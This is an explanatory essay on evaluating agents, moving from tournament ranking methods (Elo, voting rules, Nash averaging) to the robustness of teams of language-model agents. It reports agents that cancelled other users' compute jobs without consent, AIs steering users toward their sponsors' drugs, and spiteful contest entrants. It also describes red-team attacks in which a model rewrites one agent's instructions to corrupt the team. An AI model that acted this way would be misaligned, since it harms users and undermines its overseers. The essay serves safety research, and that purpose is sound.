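Elo rates all players on one scale of strength, so it can't represent cycles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

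Smith and colleagues also used voting rules, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the entrants by score. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an entrant beats in a majority of scenarios. Ranked Pairs accepts these majorities one at a time, largest first, and skips any that would create a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries uses a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an entrant and the payoff is the margin between their picks. The entrants in the equilibrium mix take the top places, then the method removes them and repeats with the rest.

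The top five by Elo went on to a final, where they played with one another and the baseline. The table shows the finalists' places.

| Entrant | Elo, first round | Maximal lotteries, first round | Copeland, first round | Ranked Pairs, first round | Elo, final | All three voting rules, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
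| Super agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

In the first round, every method in the table ranked MegaMind first or joint first, but the next places varied by method. Maximal lotteries placed three entrants together behind it, with weights of 43%, 31% and 25%, which suggests a cycle among them. If the organisers had picked the five finalists by Ranked Pairs, Cgcal would have missed the final, which it won.

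In the final, Elo and all three voting rules produced the same top three. This is weaker confirmation than four independent results would be, because by Copeland's count each finalist beat everyone below it, so there were no cycles, and without cycles the three voting rules have to give the same order. Only Elo could have given a different order, and it did for the bottom three places.

Changing the co-players affected the ranking more than changing the method did. By Copeland's count, MegaMind beat all 25 others in the first round but only two of the other five in the final. Its Elo lead over Cgcal had been only 24 points, which predicts a 53% chance of winning. A ranking based on averages depends on the co-players in the test, and a modest change in them moved MegaMind from first to last place by Elo.

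### An opponent that chooses the co-players

Maximal lotteries already involve a worst case, since the equilibrium mix is one that no rival entrant can beat on average. Balduzzi and colleagues' method, Nash averaging, applies the same idea to scores with tasks or co-players. Let $S_{ij}$ be entrant $i$'s score with co-player $j$. One player chooses a mixture $x$ of entrants to make the expected score as high as possible, and an opponent chooses a mixture $y$ of co-players to make it as low as possible:

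$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i\, S_{ij}\, y_j$$

If $y^*$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture, entrant $i$'s rating is its average score against that mixture:

$$r_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, y^*_j$$

When there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly.

Nash averaging differs from ranking entrants by their own lowest scores. In the A/B game from the first section, both entrants get a rating of 5 against the opponent's even mixture of X and Y, although A's lowest score is 0 and B's is 4. More generally, all the entrants that the first player uses in equilibrium tie for first place. Nash averaging finds the best mixture of entrants, which may include one with a terrible weakness if another entrant compensates for it.

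Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on Atari games, where learning programs had higher average scores than people. Under this method, human players tied with the best programs, presumably because the opponent could concentrate on games that people still played better.

### A copied co-player and a freak one

Nash averaging is meant to ignore copies. Suppose A and B now stand for two other entrants, with these scores:

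| Entrant | Easy co-player | Hard co-player | Freak co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The order depends on who is in the pool:

| Pool | Average, A | Average, B | Lowest, A | Lowest, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Easy twice, and hard | 8 | 7.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Easy, hard and freak | 4.7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With one easy and one hard co-player, B has both the higher average and the higher lowest score. A second copy of the easy co-player puts A ahead on average, though it provides no new information about either entrant. The lowest scores don't change, and neither do the Nash averaging ratings, which equal the lowest scores here because both entrants do worst with the same co-player. When the opponent in Nash averaging mixes several co-players, it divides a copied co-player's share among the copies, so the ratings still don't change.

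Copies of an agent can affect rankings in real contests because the co-players are often other entrants. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an agent inflates the Elo rating of whoever beats it. Concordia's organisers addressed this with a rule disqualifying teams that submitted more than one entry. Ratings are also harder to protect from the effects of copies in games with several players and mixed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a copy-proof method, notes that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to such games did not guarantee this protection.

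The last row of the table shows the opposite weakness. With the freak co-player, A scores 1 and B scores 0. This small difference decides the worst-case order, so B's lead of 5 with the hard co-player no longer counts. The average order does not change. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a related criticism of Nash averaging, which may evaluate agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others.

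A partial remedy is to rescale the scores so that, with each co-player, the better entrant gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. A and B then tie under Nash averaging, whether or not the freak is included. But rescaling makes a difference of 1 with the freak count as much as a difference of 5 with the hard co-player. It also makes the scores with the freak identical to those with the easy co-player, because A outscores B with both.

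*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that ignoring copies also has a drawback, because it leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. If nine in ten of the partners an agent will meet resemble the easy co-player, an organiser can enter that co-player nine times to match those proportions, and the average will then rank agents correctly for those conditions. Copies are a problem only when their number reflects how the organisers assembled the test rather than which partners the agent will meet.

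### Equilibrium from rankings, and for each context

Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with rankings and treats the opponent's mixture as a set of votes over the player's actions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Then 25% of the votes rank the player's actions by how well they do against rock (paper, rock, scissors), 30% by how well they do against paper (scissors, paper, rock), and 45% by how well they do against scissors (rock, scissors, paper). A voting rule then picks the best response. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, rock averages 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.8, so the player's best response is rock. In equilibrium, each side uses only actions that win the vote created by the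 other side's mixture.

Gemp and colleagues applied this to Atari results, with one side choosing a mixture of programs and the other a mixture of games. Each program received one of four grades per game instead of a score. Rainbow, a learning program, ranked first in this worst-case setting, where an adversary chooses how much each game counts. Nine voting rules had also ranked it first when every game counted equally.

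The method's drawback is that, under simple voting rules, a game between adversaries may no longer be zero-sum once rankings replace scores. A linear program then can't find the equilibrium, and the equilibrium loses the minimax theorem's guarantee.

A single ranking may also hide that different agents suit different jobs. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents NashEval, which solves a separate game for each context, such as a prompt or a type of user. Each of two players chooses a mixture of agents, and the first player's payoff is the share of judges who prefer its agent minus the share who prefer the second player's. The agents in the equilibrium mixture are the winners for that context.

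These methods use an equilibrium because a group's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. If one judge ranks three agents A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. NashEval must also handle missing comparisons, since each prompt usually comes with judgements on only a few agents. It first estimates the missing payoffs, correcting for bias in how the data arose, and then trains a model to predict the equilibrium mixture directly from the context.

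Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models answering 8,742 prompts and on five driving programs in 256 configurations. Exploitability here is the lead that the strongest opposing mixture would have among the judges, averaged over contexts.

| Method | Exploitability, language models | Exploitability, driving programs |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Rating for each context, bias corrected | 0.395 | 0.099 |
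| Maximal lottery, one for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

NashEval is the least exploitable method on both tests, but the gain is small on language models, where a well-chosen rival mixture would still lead it by 38 percentage points. On that test, an uncorrected rating model narrowly beat NashEval head to head, although it was more exploitable. In simulations with a single judge, where cycles can't arise, NashEval did about as well as the corrected rating model.

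### How well simpler methods do

Elo's theoretical flaws may matter little in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking methods by how quickly they approach the right order when results arrive one sample at a time. It used artificial data with a known right order, and simulated results for eight Atari players on 57 games. The table gives the average error in identifying and ordering the top three over 10,000 samples, on a scale from 0 to 1.

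| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every sample. Elo did well on both kinds of data, and Lanctot and colleagues call it consistently reliable. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for ratings that contradict as few observed results as possible, did better on Atari. The plain average was excellent on artificial data but very poor on Atari, even with each game's scores rescaled to the same range.

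Lanctot and colleagues attribute Nash averaging's poor results to the opponent's preference for tasks on which the agents score badly. The ranking of the agents on those tasks may be far from the right one. In 15 of the 57 Atari games, the ranking differs greatly from the reference ranking.

However, the reference order favours some methods. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari players, so Lanctot and colleagues used the order that differs least, on average, from the orders in the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find nearly the same order, while Nash averaging is designed to find something else. Nash averaging's high error shows that it estimates a typical order poorly, but the experiment doesn't test whether it finds the agents that hold up best against an adversary.

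### Entrants who gain by harming rivals

Ranking entrants against their own co-players also changes how they should play. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player occasionally gets a chance to make the other lose 100 points, undetected and without losing any itself. Doing so doesn't help a player who only wants points, but a player who wants a high rank always has a reason to do it, because a rival's loss may move it up a place. It would even give up a few points for the chance.

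The incentive is strongest in small contests. Ranking turns any game between two entrants into a zero-sum one, whereas a random opponent in a large field is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself, and more in complex games. Melting Pot avoids the problem because its background players aren't competing for a place. Concordia's final didn't avoid it, since the six finalists played with one another. Spite may not have affected the result, but one entrant described its agent as manipulating opponents in a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed the scenarios around mutual gains.

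Ranking agents by their worst result would make spite more effective than ranking them by their average. In a round-robin contest with 40 entrants, a single loss of 100 points lowers the victim's average over 39 opponents by about 2.6 points, but it can lower the victim's worst result by the full 100. A spiteful entrant could therefore be the one unusual co-player that determines a chosen rival's score.

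Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Everyone in Group A plays everyone in Group B, and the organisers rank each entrant only within its own group. No entrant plays anyone it is ranked against, so it can't improve its rank by harming an opponent. This works whether entrants are ranked by worst-case or average performance.

The split makes the results less informative, because each of 40 entrants meets 20 opponents instead of 39. It also produces two winners who have faced different opponents. If the organisers publish the programs or their scores, outsiders can combine the groups into one table. Entrants would then benefit from spite again if people take that table seriously. Publishing only the two rankings would make combining the groups harder, but readers couldn't tell a close second place from a distant one.

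## Choosing a design for a team of language-model agents

A tournament ranks individual agents, but the designer of a team of language-model agents has to choose between whole configurations. A planted instruction, a bug or a dishonest supplier may make one member work against the rest. The designer would like to know how badly each configuration could then perform, but nobody can check everything a language model might write. Researchers have mostly searched for damaging behaviour or measured average results with particular faults.

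### How MaMa searches for a safe design

Nöther and colleagues treat design as a game in which the designer commits first and an adversary who has seen the design replies. (Economists call this a Stackelberg game.) Their method, MaMa, has a language model on each side and works as follows:

1. The designing model takes an earlier design, favouring those with high scores, and makes a small change, such as adding an agent that reviews messages.
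2. The attacking model tries 25 attacks on the new design. In each one it picks an agent and rewrites its instructions, using what it learned from the strongest attacks so far.
3. A judging model rates the safety of each run from 1 to 5. The five lowest ratings give the design's safety score.
4. A second judge rates the quality of the team's work when nobody attacks it.
5. After 25 rounds, MaMa returns the design with the highest sum of safety and quality.

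The initial designs already had common safeguards, including limits on which tools each agent could use. The table gives the average of the five lowest safety ratings out of 25 for four simulated jobs.

| Job | Initial design, no attack | Initial design, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked | MaMa's design, different attacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
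| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 3.86 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 4.00 |

A single corrupted agent made the initial travel planner and personal assistant very unsafe. MaMa's designs restored most of the lost safety, often by involving at least three agents in an action, with one requesting it, another drafting it and a third approving it. Quality on ordinary work stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three jobs.

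Nöther and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacker had to bring about a specified harmful action, and a fixed rule, rather than a judge's opinion, decided whether it had succeeded. In travel planning, the attacker's success rate fell from 56% with the initial safeguards to 17% with MaMa's design. In code generation, it fell from 47% to 25%.

Most of the designs remained safe when the adversary controlled up to three agents, although MaMa had prepared them for only one. When MaMa prepared them for three, quality fell in all four jobs, while safety rose in two and fell in two. In the personal assistant, quality dropped from 3.4 to 1.5 and safety rose from 4.0 to 4.2. Ranking by safety alone would put this barely useful assistant above the original, and a team that never does anything above both. MaMa avoids this by adding the quality score, but the designer then has to decide how much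 quality to give up for a point of safety.

### Found and proved worst cases

The most damaging attack that a search finds gives only an upper bound on a design's guarantee, because another search might find a more damaging one. In Nöther and colleagues' comparison of attacking models on the travel task, the safety score was 4.84 when a small Mistral model attacked and 2.2 when Gemma 3 did. A tester who had tried only the Mistral model would have thought the team almost perfectly safe. GPT-5-mini, though more capable than either, lowered the score only to 3.9, perhaps because it sometimes refused to attack.

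Nöther and colleagues report that trying more than 25 attacks rarely turned up stronger ones. This suggests that their attacker had found about the strongest attacks it could, but a different attacker might find stronger ones. In code generation, switching to Gemma lowered the score of MaMa's design from 4.63 to 4.00. As with the defended versions of KataGo, success against known attacks is weak evidence of success against new kinds.

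MaMa's score isn't strictly an upper bound on the guaranteed value either, because the method runs each attack only once. Suppose each of 25 attacks has a one-in-five chance of cutting the rating from 5 to 1. About five will succeed, so the five lowest ratings will average close to 1, even though each attack's expected rating is 4.2. A tester who wants a bound can rerun the strongest attack many times and average the ratings. Luck probably explains only part of the drop in the table, since the five lowest ratings without an attack still averaged at least 4.29.

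Proved guarantees exist for narrower tasks, such as getting agents to agree on a number. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies a method from distributed computing to teams of language models. "Byzantine" members may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things. In each round, an agent discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest with its own. Suppose four honest agents start with estimates of 10, 12, 12 and 14, and a fifth agent is hostile. If each honest agent ignores the highest value above its own and the lowest below its own, the hostile agent can never pull an honest agent outside the range from 10 to 14, because anything it sends from outside that range is the most extreme value and gets dropped. If the agents are well enough connected, the honest ones also converge on a common value.

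This holds for any behaviour of the fifth agent, including behaviour nobody has tested. But it guarantees only that the answer lies between the honest agents' first estimates, which may all be wrong. It also requires honest agents to apply the rule mechanically. An agent that reads the other agents' arguments might be persuaded to change its estimate, and the proof doesn't cover that.

A team can exceed a proved worst-case limit in an experiment without contradicting it, because its malicious members may not behave as badly as possible. According to a classical result, a network can reliably reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine, which means at most two out of seven. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language models still reached consensus on school mathematics problems with six malicious members out of seven.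 Those malicious agents were evidently far from the worst case. Six members who acted exactly like honest agents with a different answer would be impossible to tell from an honest majority.

### Which structures withstand a faulty member

Other researchers choose a type of fault in advance and compare the average damage it does to different structures. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all communication goes both ways. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent oversees others that also communicate with each other. They made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made inconspicuous errors or by inserting errors into its messages.

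Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents alone and disrupted the messages between them, which might be lost, late, incomplete or corrupted. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks. The two studies give very different orders:

| Structure | Average loss with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
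|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Linear | 23.7% | 3.3% |

Hierarchical teams did best in the first study and flat teams in the second. Both groups of researchers give essentially the same reason, that the agent needing the information could get it from more than one source. Huang and colleagues point out that the judge in a hierarchical team sees several agents' answers to the same question, so it can reject a bad one. In Zhou and colleagues' flat teams, an agent could still obtain the evidence by another path when the message carrying it failed. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults in the handover of evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. When that message never arrived, the flat teams' completion rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault affected a request for action or the report that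 came back, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

A designer can therefore learn more by checking whether each important piece of information has a second route than by choosing a structure by name. A second route also helps more than a different model. In matched trials, switching to the flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failures, while switching the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. A second route doesn't help when the same fault affects every route.

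The figures for faulty agents are less reliable than they appear in the table. The six systems differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents as well as in structure. Two of them, one linear and one flat, ran only the programming task, where errors did the most damage, and this may have made those structures look worse. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues also report losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two kinds of fault, which are hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5%. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long out of date.

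More importantly, the researchers chose which agent would be faulty, and in the hierarchical teams they chose one of the agents doing the work, never the judge. In a flat and a linear team, corrupting an agent that hands out the work did more damage than corrupting one that does it. The linear team's programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

The damage a hostile agent does can depend heavily on its position. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes five ways of connecting five agents. Two use a majority vote, and the other three (a star, a chain and a cycle) let one designated agent decide. Suppose that honest agents always know the right answer and never change their minds. A single hostile agent then can't change the result of a vote. In the other three arrangements, it ruins the decision one time in five if its position is random and every time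 if it can choose its position. A chain therefore looks fairly reliable when results are averaged over positions, but its guaranteed value is zero. MaMa lets the attacker choose the position, so its scores are better evidence of how a design copes with a hostile member, although its search may miss the worst attack.

Extra checks can help the weaker structures. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to correct messages. In a linear team that wrote code, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two checks together raised it to 75.0. But the inspector sees and can alter every message, so it would be an obvious target for an attacker who could choose which agent to corrupt.

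### Teams in which nobody is faulty

A team can do badly even when each member would behave well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. The data provided make it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents have to decide how much of each to give up. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches.

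With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's average safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. With the two weakest models, the gap was 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A designer can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaved on another task.

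Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts of the job, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. The table gives each configuration's gain in safety over the plain team, in percentage points across the five models. The last column gives the gain that remains after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

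| Configuration | Gain in safety | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead is a programmer who is responsible for the whole program and can change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that a lead helps by making sure somebody tests and repairs the program. The specification helps differently, apparently by making each programmer more cautious. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

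Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the configurations by their 10th-percentile score, roughly the third-worst of 30 runs, and found much the same order. This score reflects bad luck among loyal members, so it can differ greatly from a guaranteed value. The configuration with the best average and 10th percentile might have a very poor guarantee, because a hostile safety lead could use its access to every file to undo everyone else's work. A designer worried about a compromised member could require a second agent to approve the lead's changes, as MaMa's designs do.

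*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users and share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each user has their own agent, and scores both by the outcome for the whole group. When users shared a computing budget, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

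The ranking changed in the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% of the time with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, so they weren't completely isolated from one another.

The best remedy also depended on the setting. In the computing task, adding a lead told to maximise total value made teams of four and eight users perform better than the coordinator. In group bookings, agents often paid before reading a message about another user's wishes, and letting only a lead pay worked no better than a plain rerun. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 bookings, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

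These averages are a poor guide to what any one user can count on. In the computing task, agents could cancel each other's jobs. Opus 5 agents never did so without consent, but GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs about four to seven times per trial. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher than the others. A hostile agent with the same powers could keep cancelling one user's jobs, leaving that user with almost nothing. Paliskara and colleagues tried one version in which only the lead could change jobs. This removes that threat, but each user then depends on the lead's judgement and on what the other agents tell it.

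### Guarantees that rely on the agents' own goals

If every agent pursues its own goals, a designer looking for the worst case can consider only behaviour that serves those goals. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who consults one AI that might be misaligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who can choose between several AIs, none of which has exactly the user's goals.

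Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's. Let $u(a, y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ when the true situation is $y$, and let $U_i(a, y)$ be the payoff to the $i$-th AI, all between 0 and 1. There must be weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $b$ such that, for every action and situation,

$$\left| \sum_i w_i U_i(a, y) + b - u(a, y) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

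In one of the paper's examples, AIs want patients to recover but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each is right for half of all patients. The right drug is worth 0.4 to the user and to both AIs, and each AI gets another 0.6 whenever the user chooses its sponsor's drug.

| Drug chosen | User | A's AI | B's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correctly | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
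| A, wrongly | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B, wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The average is always the user's payoff plus 0.3, so the condition holds exactly and $\varepsilon$ is 0. Each AI still prefers to recommend its sponsor's drug to every patient. If A's AI were the only one available, it could do that, and the user's average payoff would be 0.2.

Suppose the user evaluates both AIs and then relies on whichever is more useful. If the user has chosen A's AI and it always recommends A, B's AI averages 0.2. By giving honest advice, B's AI would win the user over and average 0.7, so the biased arrangement is not an equilibrium. The general proof is similar. If the user did badly in equilibrium, any of the AIs could attract the user by acting as a perfectly aligned AI would. Since none of them would gain by this, each must already do at least as well as it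 would under perfect advice, and so must their weighted average. That average matches the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$, so Collina and colleagues conclude that in every equilibrium the user gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide. Under further conditions, they prove similar results for a user who talks to all the AIs.

A bound that holds in every equilibrium is stronger than the gamma value for coalitions, which assumes the most favourable equilibrium, but weaker than a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour. In the drug example, the user gets 0.4 in every equilibrium. If both AIs can behave arbitrarily, they can give useless advice, and the user can secure only 0.2 by picking a drug without help. The bound also fails if the AIs collude, malfunction or misjudge what would attract the user.

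The experiments tested the condition and the conclusion separately. For the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, with one prompt standing in for the user and 100 reworded prompts standing in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. With real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. In the film test, an equally weighted average did worse than the best single AI, so the weights matter, but the user never has to find them because the theorem requires only that they exist. However, the theorem limits the largest error over all actions and situations, and the average error could be small even if every AI is badly wrong about one choice.

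To test the conclusion, they built small games with up to six AIs and listed every equilibrium in which no AI randomises. The user's lowest payoff was never below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it. In most of the games, adding a second AI brought a significant improvement. Unlike MaMa's search, this enumeration finds the true minimum over the equilibria it covers, but it is practical only for tiny games.

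Real AIs might meet the condition by chance if each developer aims at the user's goals and misses in a different direction. Under the paper's formula, about 346 AIs are enough to reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 with 95% probability, assuming five actions, five situations and independent errors that average zero. The user could still lose up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drug example needs only two AIs because their biases are exact opposites. If developers train on similar data and their AIs make the same mistakes, consulting more AIs won't cancel those mistakes.
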